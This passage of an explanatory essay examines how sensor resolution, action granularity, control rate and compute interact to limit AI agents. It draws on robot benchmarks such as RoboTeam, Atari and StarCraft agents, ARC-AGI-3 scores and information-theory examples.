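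Sensing errors may also limit what a finer grid can do. Estimates of object positions were off by an average of 0.19 centimetres in the laptop task and 11.32 centimetres in the oven task. A half-centimetre grid could plausibly help with the laptop, but it can't correct an error of 11 centimetres. In the drawer task, however, success rose despite an average error of 4.52 centimetres. An error that is similar in every demonstration may do little harm, because the model can copy the offset along with the movement.

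### Why smaller steps can make learning harder

A finer set of actions gives the agent more options to learn about.

Suppose an agent has to find the best setting of a dial marked from 0 to 100, and it has 1,000 attempts. Each attempt gives a score with a random error of about 10 points. If the agent tries every setting equally often and learns about each one separately, the results are:

| Settings on the dial | Furthest the best setting can be from the ideal | Attempts per setting | Error in each average score |
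|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5 | 200 | 0.7 |
| 101 | 0.5 | about 10 | 3.2 |
| 1,001 | 0.05 | about 1 | 10 |

Going from 5 settings to 101 removes a large rounding error and makes the scores moderately noisier. Increasing the number again to 1,001 removes almost no further rounding error, but makes the scores so noisy that the agent will often choose a bad setting. With 100 times as many attempts, the scores for 1,001 settings would be about as reliable as those for 10 settings were before. The best number of settings therefore grows with search time in training, which means that two of the four axes interact.

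The agent would need fewer attempts if it knew that neighbouring settings have similar effects. Bian and colleagues' controllers did not have this knowledge built in. The network treated bins 500 and 501 as no more related than bins 1 and 1,001, which may be why the controllers performed worse with so many bins.

Yi and colleagues' models handled 512 bins much better. The one-pass model's training gave some credit to bins near the right one, which hinted at the order of the bins. The model that refines its plans had no such hint but learned much of the order anyway. In models trained on real two-armed robots, adjacent bins had similar internal representations, and this similarity faded to chance level for bins about 45 apart. Imitation may also make fine bins easier to learn, because a demonstration gives the right bin directly, whereas trial and error gives only a score for the bin the robot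 tried. Both explanations are plausible, but the two teams used different robots, networks and tasks, so comparing their results doesn't prove either one.

Harder learning may also be why finer acceleration did not raise the proxy reward in the 2022 traffic experiment.

### How often a game-playing agent can act

Researchers can vary the control rate in games without changing the available actions. Atari games run at 60 frames a second. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues had their agent choose an action on every fourth frame and repeat it in between, so it made 15 decisions a second. Since choosing an action took much more computation than running the game, the agent could play nearly four times as much with the same amount of computation.

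Frame-skipping also makes it easier to learn which actions lead to reward. If a shot takes two seconds to hit its target, the reward comes 120 decisions after the shot at the full rate but only 30 with frame-skipping. An agent that discounts future reward by 1% per decision would value that reward at 30% of its full amount at the full rate and 74% with frame-skipping.

Lowering the control rate can also limit what an agent observes. In Space Invaders, the lasers blink, and an agent that looked only at every fourth frame could not see them. Mnih and colleagues switched to every third frame for that game.

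The best rate varies from game to game. In *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari* (2015), Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues found that the number of skipped frames strongly affected success in all six Atari games they tested. In two of the games, skipping many frames produced the best results reported at the time.

In later contests against professional players, developers restricted their agents' speed to make the games fairer. OpenAI Five, a system that played the team battle game Dota 2, chose an action about 7.5 times a second. In 2018, OpenAI raised the system's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds, closer to a human player's. OpenAI saw no change in how the system played, and attributed its strength more to teamwork than to reflexes. The slower system beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019.

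AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, had limits on both what it could see and how fast it could act. An early version could see all the visible parts of the map at once, while a human player has to move a camera around. That version won its first ten matches against two professionals. A newer version that had to use the camera then lost a live game to one of them. This is weak evidence that the camera made the difference, because it was only one game and the newer version had also trained for less time.

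Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) that the final version of AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players, even though it used a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. In a smaller experiment, tightening the limit on actions reduced performance substantially, but loosening it also made the agent worse. The researchers suggest that with the looser limit, the agent put more effort into small tactical manoeuvres and less into learning varied strategies. If so, a higher control rate can hurt learning in much the same way as too many bins.

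More recent game agents separate how often they look from how often they act. *Lumine* (2025), by Tan, Li and colleagues, describes an agent that plays the adventure game Genshin Impact from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse. It looks at the screen five times a second and produces 30 actions a second, or six actions per look. It stops to reason at length only when it needs to. The agent finished a five-hour storyline about as efficiently as human players.

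### Joints, hand positions and whole tasks

A designer also has to choose whether a robot's commands set the angle of each joint, give a position for the hand, or name a task for another controller to carry out. Switching between these levels can change the step size, the number of decisions and the kinds of action available together, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of granularity.

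Specifying an arm's target as joint angles instead of a hand position can make very little difference. Yi and colleagues trained the same four kinds of model to output target joint angles instead of target hand positions, and no success rate changed by more than 0.8 percentage points. In both cases, the model specified where the arm should go, not how much force each motor should apply.

The reference point for a position mattered much more. Specifying positions relative to the robot's base, instead of the hand's current position, lowered the success rate of the one-pass continuous model from 38.8% to 17.4%, but that of the one-pass binned model only from 49.2% to 46.8%. When the range has to cover the whole workspace, small movements take up a small part of it, and this seems to have hurt the continuous models more.

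In Palma and colleagues' system, the language model names only a few key positions for each hand, and a separate motion planner works out how to move the joints between them. The model succeeded in 70.5% of attempts across 13 simulated tasks and in 53.3% of attempts across three tasks on two real robot arms.

Palma and colleagues also fitted XGBoost, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, to the same ten demonstrations. It predicted the same kind of key positions and succeeded 49.1% of the time. Much of the system's ability therefore comes from the interface rather than the language model. The interface supplies the locations of the relevant objects and leaves the detailed movement to the planner.

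A robot model that uses camera images and sets joint velocities directly succeeded in only 20.2% of attempts. Comparing it with the other models does not isolate the effect of the level of command, because it had learned from single-arm robots and had to interpret images instead of reading object positions.

Anthropic's robotics study compared general-purpose language models at different levels of control over a robot. The models mostly failed when they drove the robot's joints directly and did better when they supervised a trained controller. A walking robot needs many small corrections every second, and each one depends on the latest state of its body. A supervising model can decide where the robot should go next and leave those corrections to the controller, which was trained to make them. The model then has coarser control over the joints, but the combined system is more capable than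 the model driving the joints directly.

A language model's success rate with a robot is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kind of commands the model gives. Suppose a model completes most of its tasks with a simulated humanoid. If it does so by setting every joint itself, direct control is no longer the obstacle that Anthropic found it to be. If it gives instructions such as "walk forward" to a trained controller, the result fits Anthropic's finding, and the controller accounts for part of the success.

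## Whether sharper perception makes an agent more capable

A robot with a precise hand will still miss a cup if its camera is too blurry to locate it. To find out how much perception matters, researchers can keep an agent's commands the same and change only what it sees. Fan, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *RoboTeam* with language models that control teams of simulated robot arms through cameras.

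### Many arms in a world that never pauses

RoboTeam has 36 tasks, covering four kinds of job, each with three team sizes and three levels of difficulty. Teams range from 4 to 16 arms. In Transport, the arms deliver items to target boards. In Mosaic, they build a picture out of coloured cubes, typically 162. In Relay, they pass long timbers from arm to arm in mid-air. In Dial, they find a hidden code by turning and holding spring-loaded knobs, guided only by a display of the highest number of correct dials so far.

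The simulated world keeps running while a model computes its next action. Language models take seconds to respond, so none of the tasks needs fast reactions, but slow decisions use up the 24 hours allowed for each task. Within that limit, the agent can retry a failed step any number of times.

The agent gets 1280×800-pixel colour images from 14 to 69 fixed cameras, along with readings of its arms' positions. It gets no depth measurements or object positions. It acts through a single tool, which can move an arm to a chosen pose or make a gripper open, close or grasp.

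The agent can also write and run its own programs. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol used such programs to measure positions in images in 31 of its 36 runs. One program found the bright label on a cylinder in images from two cameras, worked out the line of sight from each camera to the label, and took the point where the two lines came closest as the label's position.

### From 36 completed tasks to 14

Fan and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol on all 36 tasks under several conditions. In one, the model received the true position of every object instead of images. In another, they shrank every image to 128×80 pixels, a hundredth of the original pixel count. In a third, the model kept the full-resolution images but had no code tools.

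| What the agent had | Tasks completed (of 36) | Completed at the hardest level (of 12) | Failed grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True object positions, code tools | 36 | 12 | 0.3% |
| Sharp images, code tools | 28 | 10 | 23.0% |
| Low-resolution images, code tools | 14 | 2 | 40.5% |
| Sharp images, no code tools | 13 | 2 | 31.1% |

The first row is not quite comparable with the others because one agent controlled every arm in the true-position condition, while in the other three it could hand arms over to copies of itself. A single agent with sharp images and code tools completed 27 tasks and failed 33.4% of its grasps. The same model, with the same arms and commands, almost never missed when given the objects' true positions, so most of those failed grasps probably came from errors in locating objects.

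The agent completed 28 tasks with sharp images. With low-resolution images, it failed 15 of those and completed only one that it had failed with sharp images. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons). The evidence that true positions help more than sharp images is weaker. With true positions, the agent completed the same 28 tasks and eight more, but the corrected p-value is 0.055.

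With sharp images and code tools, the agent did about equally well at all three difficulty levels, completing 9, 9 and 10 of the 12 tasks at each level. With neither, it completed about half of the 24 easier tasks but only two of the 12 hardest, and it completed no Mosaic tasks, compared with five of nine when it had both.

### Why one pixel can be too large

During a Mosaic task with low-resolution images, the agents wrote in their notes that one pixel covered about 14.5 millimetres. The two harder levels of Mosaic require the centre of each cube to be within 6 millimetres of the centre of its cell.

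Suppose an agent can tell which pixel contains the centre of a cell but not where in the pixel it lies. If it aims for the middle of the pixel, it can be wrong by up to half a pixel in each direction:

| Image width in pixels | Width of one pixel | Largest error in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 14.5 mm | 7.3 mm |
| 256 | 7.3 mm | 3.6 mm |
| 640 | 2.9 mm | 1.5 mm |
| 1,280 | 1.5 mm | 0.7 mm |

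At the lowest resolution, the true centre could be anywhere in a square 14.5 millimetres wide. A circle with a radius of 6 millimetres covers about 54% of that square, so roughly half of the cubes would land within the tolerance. The agent needs all 162 to do so, and the chance of that is effectively zero. At twice the resolution, the largest possible error is about 5.1 millimetres, so every cube would be close enough.

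On this simple model, the first doubling of resolution makes an impossible task possible, and later increases add nothing. Going from 128 to 1,280 pixels across gives about 3.3 more bits of information about position in each direction. By Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, each bit lets the agent reduce entropy by at most one extra bit, but most of that reduction doesn't count towards success when the task only requires a cube to be within 6 millimetres of its target.

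An agent can be more or less precise than pixel size alone would suggest. A program can locate a cube's centre to within a fraction of a pixel by averaging over all the cube's pixels, but errors in the arm's motion add to errors in the measurement. With sharp images, the agent's final error in the small and medium Mosaic tasks was typically 1 to 2 millimetres, and only two of 702 cubes ended up more than 6 millimetres off. Fan and colleagues tested only one reduced resolution, so the resolution at which performance starts to fall is still unknown.

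A task's design can also reduce the precision an agent needs. With teams of 8 or 12 arms, fewer conditions completed the easiest level of Transport than the middle one. At the middle level, items plug into sockets that hold them in place, while at the easiest level the targets are flat and the agent has to judge from images whether an item is inside its square.

### The combination that is missing

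Fan and colleagues removed sharp images and code tools separately but never together. Testing an agent without either would help show whether the two contributions are separable.

An agent that otherwise completes 28 tasks completes 14 fewer with low-resolution images and 15 fewer without code tools. If the losses add up, an agent with low-resolution images and no code tools should complete none, since 28 − 14 − 15 = −1. If the losses are independent, each leaves a fixed share of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete. Low resolution leaves 14/28 and the loss of code tools leaves 13/28, so the agent should complete 28 × 14/28 × 13/28 = 6.5 tasks.

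A third possibility is that sharp images and code tools are useful mainly together, because the agent uses code to measure details that only a sharp image contains. If so, an agent that already lacked one would lose little more without the other, and would still complete about 13 tasks. This would resemble the game with eight disturbances, in which the weaker of the sensor and the actuator limits the agent's performance.

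| How the losses combine | Tasks completed with neither | Failed grasps with neither |
|---|---|---|
| They add up | 0 | 49% |
| They are independent | 6.5 | 47% |
| They affect the same process | About 13 | About 41% |

Counting tasks makes this test harder to interpret. Without code tools, the agent completes only 13 tasks, so it can't lose another 14 to low resolution. Some tasks are also harder than others, and both losses affect the hard ones most. Calculating the independent prediction separately for the hardest level and the two easier ones raises it from 6.5 to 7.7, so a result slightly above 6.5 would not prove that the two losses interact.

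The share of failed grasps is further from 0% and 100%, and each condition includes thousands of grasps. A failure rate well above 49% would suggest the code tools had been making up for some of the missing detail. With low-resolution images, the agents wrote programs that fitted a cube's known size to its outline.

Even with this result, the test would not isolate two of the four axes. An agent without code tools loses its working files and its ability to script the arms' movements, as well as its ability to measure images.

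Each condition also ran only once. When Fan and colleagues repeated the 12 hardest tasks twice with sharp images and code tools, the agent completed 8 and 9, compared with 10 the first time. A single run is probably enough to tell 13 completed tasks from none, but not 6.5 from 7.7. All the results come from simulation, and the 36 tasks are variations on only four jobs. No condition paused the world, so some of the failures at low resolution may have come from running out of time.

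The resolution test used only one model, and a weaker one would probably have given a different result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed about as many tasks with sharp images as GPT-6.1 Sol, but four other models failed between 59% and 94% of their grasps and completed at most three tasks each, so low resolution could reduce each model's total by no more than three. The value of a sharp image therefore depends on the model that receives it, as the interaction view predicts.

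### A test with all four combinations

*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two other aids, using neither, each alone, and both together. One aid was the exact state of every object, in addition to the robot's own sensors. The other was unlimited resets, which let the agent return to a saved moment and try again, a form of search at run time. The experiment used 391 of the harder tasks from the paper's benchmark, which has 1,156 simulated tasks for 47 robots.

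| Tasks completed | No resets | Unlimited resets |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors only | 28% | 53% |
| Sensors and exact object states | 45% | 68% |

Exact states raised the success rate by 17 percentage points without resets and by 15 with them. If the gains were additive, an agent with both aids would complete 70% of the tasks, close to the actual 68%. If each aid multiplied the success rate by a fixed factor, the agent would complete 85%. On average, then, better information and more attempts contributed almost independently, which is good evidence for the separate-axes view.

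The average hides a difference between kinds of task. Wang and colleagues divided each task into stages and looked at where GPT-6 Astra had failed with neither aid. Some stages needed precision, such as a tight fit, an exact path or contact with a moving object. Others were coarse, such as putting an object into a container. They then checked how many of the failed tasks the agent completed in later runs:

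| Where the first attempt failed | Second run without either aid | With exact states | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise stage (91 tasks) | 19% | 21% | 36% |
| Coarse stage (97 tasks) | 14% | 34% | not compared here |

With exact states, many tasks that had failed at coarse stages succeeded, but almost none that had failed at precise stages did. This looks like the opposite of the result in RoboTeam, where true positions helped most on jobs that needed millimetre accuracy.

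The difference may come from what the agent must do after locating an object. RoboTeam's tool can move a gripper to any pose the agent names, so an accurate position is most of what the agent needs to place a cube. Fitting parts together or catching a ball also depends on contact forces and timing, so the agent needs more than coordinates to work out how to move. If this is right, better sensing would help only until control becomes the limit. This explanation is untested, and the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

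### Detail that a model fails to use

A camera can record more detail than a model can use. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from visual perception errors. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

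The models received uncropped images, and people could usually answer from the same pictures, so the images normally contained the necessary detail and sharper ones would not obviously help. In 16% of the failures, the error involved an object that was partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over, and extra pixels can't show what is behind another object.

More reasoning did not help much on vision questions either. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into families of four similar ones and gave credit for a family only if the model answered each question correctly on four attempts. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions.

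The 73% share of errors attributed to perception does not describe everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly, and 58% of the final questions included an image. The figure also relies on an AI model's classification of the errors, though a second model put the share at 72%. The comparison of reasoning effort is more informative because it uses the same model and questions throughout.

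These results complicate the definition of sensor precision. If a model miscounts keys that are clearly visible, its camera distinguishes the states of the world but its network doesn't. Whether this counts as a bad sensor or a weak model depends on where the agent's boundary lies.

In *HIVE-Bench*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used robots with an image-reading network called DINOv3, which divides each picture into small patches. The robot's controller normally receives a separate description of every patch. When they replaced these descriptions with a single average and retrained the controller, success on a set of kitchen tasks fell from 31.2% to 6.4%. The camera was the same, but the controller no longer received information about where each detail was in the picture.

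### Larger images without more detail

Raising the resolution of an image usually adds detail and also gives the network more patches to process. Liang and colleagues separated these two effects by enlarging stored images from 224×224 to 320×320 pixels. The enlarged images held no new detail, but DINOv3 divided each one into 400 patches instead of 196.

Success rose by 1.17 percentage points on the kitchen tasks and by 4.17 points on a set of two-arm tabletop tasks. The smaller gain could easily be noise, since repeated training runs with other image-reading networks had standard deviations of up to about 1.7 points. The larger gain suggests that some of the benefit other resolution studies attribute to sharper images may come from extra processing.

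Images with more pixels don't always improve performance. *Where to Look and at What Precision* (2026) cites a test of OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions, in which increasing the image size from 224×224 to 384×384 pixels roughly tripled training time without improving control. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) compared images of 224×224 and 560×480 pixels in a test of vision-language models' knowledge that involved no robot actions. The larger images changed the results only slightly, mainly in categories that depend on fine detail, such as an object's state or symmetry.

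### Detail in the right place

Robots benefit more when the extra detail covers the part of the scene they are about to touch. In *HiVLA*, Yang et al. (2026) gave a robot controller a close-up of the object it had to handle, cropped from a 1080p image. When they cropped it from a 640×360 version instead, each close-up had about a ninth as many pixels, so a handle 6 pixels thick would be 2 pixels thick. Performance fell significantly on tasks with fine structures, such as lifting a pot by its thin handle.

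*Where to Look and at What Precision* uses a similar idea. With a fixed number of pixels, a close-up can show more detail only by covering a smaller area, so the best close-up depends on the next action. Controllers with these close-ups could outperform controllers that received a sharper view of the whole scene and trained for longer.

Sharper images can also help a model that checks another model's actions. In *EVE* (2025), Ali, Patlin and colleagues left a trained robot controller unchanged and added vision-language models as verifiers. When the controller's planned movements became erratic, the verifiers used images of the scene to suggest corrections. The robot did significantly better when these images had higher resolutions, up to 512 pixels. But the verifiers added little overall. In the object-placing part of a table-setting task, they raised the success rate from 56.9% to 58.6%.

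### Reading a computer screen

Agents that operate a computer from screenshots face a similar problem, because they must find and click small targets. *EngiWorld* (2026) tested three models on 100 tasks in the graphical interfaces of professional engineering software. All three scored higher with full-size screenshots than with screenshots reduced to 60% or 20% of their original width and height. A label 15 pixels tall would be 9 pixels tall at 60% and 3 pixels tall at 20%, which is too small to read.

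Some agents can avoid this problem by reading the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the items on the screen that software provides for screen readers. *ComponentBench* (2026) compared this with plain screenshots and with screenshots that have labels on the items an agent can select. These are the average success rates of six models:

| Difficulty | Accessibility tree | Labelled screenshot | Plain screenshot |
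|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| Medium | 82.0% | 75.1% | 69.8% |
| Hard | 77.4% | 66.4% | 57.6% |
| Hardest | 71.4% | 59.4% | 49.5% |

The tree's advantage over plain screenshots grew from about 5 percentage points on easy tasks to about 22 on the hardest. Labels alone recovered almost half of that 22-point difference, though they add no detail to the screenshot itself. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in picking out the right target, not in reading the screen.

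The comparison may not isolate perception, however, because better observations often come with an easier way to act. An agent with a tree or labels can often select an item by its name or number, while an agent with a plain screenshot has to give the coordinates of a click.

*ComponentBench* also rated its tasks on seven sources of difficulty. The precision a task required was the best predictor of failure, with a correlation of 0.44 across all the ways of observing the screen. The correlation was 0.41 for plain screenshots and 0.30 for the accessibility tree, so tasks that required precision were harder even for agents that did not have to find their targets in an image.

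## Whether larger models and longer search can replace better sensors and finer control

A developer who can't install a better camera or a finer valve can still buy more compute. If optimization power is a single quantity, enough compute should make up for almost any weakness in the sensors or actuators, but if the weakest component sets the limit, extra compute should eventually stop helping.

Board games isolate the effect of computation. In chess or Hex, every player sees the whole board without error and has the same legal moves, so sensors and actuators can't differ. If one program beats another, the reason must be its network, training or search.

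### Training and search in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones (2021) trained many Hex programs with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. Each program's neural network estimates who will win from a given position and which moves are promising. A tree search then uses these estimates to examine possible continuations.

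Ten times as much training compute added about 500 points on the Elo scale, also used in chess, which gives the stronger program an expected score of about 95% against the weaker one. Doubling the compute adds about 150 points, for an expected score of 70%. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), the rate was the same on every board size, and later work found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

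Jones also found that ten times the training compute cut the search needed at play time by a factor of about 15. At that rate, a program that has to examine 225 positions per move to reach a certain rating would need only 15 with ten times the training. With a hundred times the training it would need only one, leaving no search for further training to replace.

Whether more training or more search uses less total compute depends on how many moves the program will play, because training happens once and search runs at every move. If training takes a million units of compute and search takes 15 units a move, ten times the training adds 9 million units and cuts search to 1 unit a move. The extra training reduces total compute only after about 640,000 moves.

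### Smaller models with more attempts

Language models allow a similar exchange. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is a form of search at run time. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that this reasoning is worth about a tenfold increase in training compute on some science and mathematics tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that well-allocated run-time compute can let a smaller model beat a larger one on difficult reasoning tasks, though the gain depends on the task and on how the system searches and checks its answers.

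Each further gain takes much more compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many people misread charts of these gains, which show compute on a logarithmic scale. If accuracy rises by 10 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute, the chart shows a straight line, but going from 50% to 80% takes 1,000 times the compute.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) puts model size, training and run-time attempts into one compute budget. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens (fragments of words) takes about 6ND operations, and k attempts at run time take about 2Nk operations per token. A developer who halves N and doubles D uses the same amount of training compute, but each attempt then takes half as many operations, so the model can make twice as many attempts with the same run-time compute. Including run-time attempts in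 the budget shifts the best choice strongly toward small models trained on far more data than usual.

More attempts help only if the system can pick out the right answer. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts, but if the system chooses among the 20 answers at random, its success rate is still 5%. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model of this choice. In that model, extra attempts helped more than extra training when answers were scored well and the task was easy enough, but this advantage faded on harder tasks. Different models can also perform unequally with similar amounts of run-time computing. In the RoboTeam experiments, a weaker model with a similar token budget completed only one task.

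### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) extends the natural experiment to games whose rules and goals the agent isn't told and has to work out by playing. Each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. It can press one of up to five keys, undo its last action or select a cell. Nothing changes until it acts.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a typical successful human player finishes a level in 10 actions and the agent takes 20, the agent scores (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. If it takes 50, it scores 4%, and ARC Prize stops the attempt at about that point. A low score can therefore mean that the agent solved few levels or that it solved many slowly.

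These are scores on games that ARC Prize keeps private, with a minimal interface that lets a model carry little more than its own notes from one turn to the next:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

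ARC Prize's *Results* gives the July scores, and a news report by Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the November ones. Progress was not steady. Two spring models covered in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* scored 0.43% and 0.18%, no better than the March models.

These models all had the same grid and the same few keys, so better models alone took the score from almost nothing to about 80%. We can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from model size, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish these models' sizes, and training methods and run-time reasoning changed too.

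A large computing budget isn't essential. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) started from an open model with 176 billion parameters. To fit it on one graphics card, he removed some of its specialized sub-networks and stored the others at three bits per parameter. In nine hours, the system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, though the competition's games may not match those in the table. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

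### Memory and reasoning effort

Memory is the main complication in this natural experiment. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the minimal interface with one that also preserves the model's internal reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. Astra played with six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Minimal interface | Cost | With preserved reasoning | Cost |
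|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Going from low to maximum effort added 45 percentage points with the minimal interface but made hardly any difference with preserved reasoning. This is probably because a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct its understanding of the game, and more thinking per turn helps it do so. But extra effort was a poor substitute for preserved reasoning, since maximum effort with the minimal interface still scored 34 points below no extra effort with preserved reasoning.

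The run with the most thinking per turn also cost about half as much overall as the run with none, perhaps because the model wasted fewer turns. The net cost of longer search therefore depends on how much it saves elsewhere in the run.

OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar effect in an earlier model, whose score tripled when it could keep its reasoning between moves. How a system organizes its search also matters. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the easier public games from 13.3% to 95.4%, although Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result.

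These gains show how much information computing can extract from observations that already contain everything the agent needs. People solve every ARC-AGI-3 game from the same grid with the same keys, so neither the sensor nor the actuator was the limit. A blurred camera is different because its images may lack information the agent needs.

### What no calculation can recover

The data-processing inequality is a theorem of information theory about an agent that works from a reading alone. Let X be the state of the world, Y the reading, and Z anything the agent computes from Y. Then:

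I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

In plain words, no calculation on a reading can add information about the world that the reading lacks.

Suppose an object is equally likely to be at any of eight positions, 0 to 7, and the sensor reports only whether it is at 4 or above. The reading carries one bit and leaves four equally likely positions. The best possible guess is right a quarter of the time, however large the agent's model is.

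The inequality sets an upper limit, and many agents perform far below it, like the models that miscounted objects in clear pictures. For these agents, a better model may produce gains that look as if they came from a better camera. Once the model uses all the information in the image, improving it further doesn't help until more information arrives.

The same limit applies to memory. If an agent discards what it saw ten turns ago, it can later reason only from what it kept in its notes. It can recover the rest only by observing it again.

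### Getting the information another way

The theorem covers one fixed reading, so an agent can exceed the theorem's limit by taking more readings or getting information from another source.

The simplest way to compensate for an imprecise sensor is to average repeated readings, although halving the random error takes four times as many readings. Averaging can't reduce an error that every reading shares. If a thermometer has a random error of 1 °C and also reads 0.3 °C too high, the typical error of the average is about 0.44 °C after 10 readings, 0.32 °C after 100 and 0.30 °C after 10,000.

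Rounding can make repeated readings useless. If a room is at a steady 20.3 °C and the thermometer rounds to whole degrees, every reading is 20. A noisier thermometer would do better. If its measurement varies randomly by up to half a degree either way before rounding, 30% of the readings are 21 and 70% are 20, so their average approaches 20.3.

An agent can also combine readings from different kinds of sensors. A second sensor might report whether the object's position is odd or even. It also supplies only one bit, but together the two sensors narrow eight positions to two, whereas two copies of the first sensor would leave four. This improvement requires an extra sensor but very little computation.

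Prior knowledge can help an agent interpret an ambiguous sensor reading. Suppose a smudged digit on a label could equally well be a 3 or an 8, but the agent knows that 90% of such labels have a 3. If it reads the digit as a 3, it will be right 90% of the time. The extra information came from labels that somebody saw clearly in the past. A larger model can store more knowledge of this kind, but it will still misread the labels that have an 8, because the smudge looks the same on those.

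The most powerful method is to act and observe the result. Suppose the object in the earlier example is at position 5. The first reading shows that it is at 4 or above. The agent moves it down two places, and the sensor now reads below 4, so the object must have started at 4 or 5. The agent then moves it up one place, and the sensor reads 4 or above, so it started at 5. Three one-bit readings have identified which of the eight positions the object started in.

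Each further look of this kind doubles the precision, whereas averaging needs four times as many readings to do the same. But the method depends on fine control and on the object staying where the agent leaves it. If the agent could move the object only four places at a time, it would learn nothing new after the first look.

ARC-AGI-3 rewards the same strategy. Frieder's agents tested their guesses about a game's rules with short batches of actions, then recorded which guesses survived. Computation can also reduce the number of tests an agent needs, because a better reasoner can choose more informative tests and learn more from each result. With preserved reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

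All these methods except prior knowledge and extra sensors take time, which some systems don't allow. In the unstable system described earlier, any error grows by a factor of 2.5 at every step, and a controller with a one-bit sensor can't keep the error bounded, however long it computes between readings.

### Averaging between two settings

An agent with a coarse actuator can often use time in the same way. Suppose a heater can only be off or at full power. Left at full power, it would eventually hold a room 20 °C above the outdoor temperature, but the occupants want 6 °C above. This requires 30% power, a setting the heater doesn't have.

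The room's time constant is 600 minutes. When the room is 6 °C above the outdoor temperature, it cools by 6/600 = 0.01 °C a minute with the heater off and warms by (20 − 6)/600, or about 0.023 °C a minute, with the heater on. Running the heater for three minutes adds 0.07 °C, which the room loses in seven minutes with the heater off. Repeating this cycle keeps the room within a few hundredths of a degree of its target, as if the heater had a 30% setting.

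| Length of one on-off cycle | Temperature swing | Heater starts per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.07 °C | 144 |
| 100 minutes | 0.7 °C | 14 |
| 1,000 minutes | 6.7 °C | 1.4 |

A higher control rate has replaced a finer actuator, and the price is wear on parts such as a heat pump's compressor.

Faster switching doesn't remove every disadvantage of a coarse actuator. The heat an electric motor loses grows roughly with the square of its force. If a motor loses 1 unit of heat per second at a full force of 1, a steady force of 0.3 loses 0.09 units per second. A motor that uses full force 30% of the time loses 0.30, more than three times as much. A motor that can only push fully forward or fully backward has to push forward 65% of the time to average 0.3, and it loses 1.00, about 11 times as much as the steady force. These ratios are the same at any switching rate.

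Averaging also works only if the physical system smooths out the separate actions, as a heavy floor smooths out bursts of heat. A cube's final position isn't smoothed out this way. If a robot arm can stop only at points 2 centimetres apart, alternating between two of them leaves the cube at one point or the other, not halfway between.

### Fine positions from coarse moves

Planning can sometimes solve that problem by using longer search in place of finer control. Suppose an arm can slide only 5 or 7 centimetres at a time, in either direction, and the agent wants to move a cube 1 centimetre. Three moves of 5 centimetres forward and two of 7 centimetres back leave the cube 1 centimetre from its starting point. An agent that searches five moves ahead would find this sequence, but one that considers a single move at a time never would.

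The longer route takes five moves instead of one and needs space to move back and forth. If each move has an independent random error of 0.1 centimetres, the error after five moves is about 0.22 centimetres.

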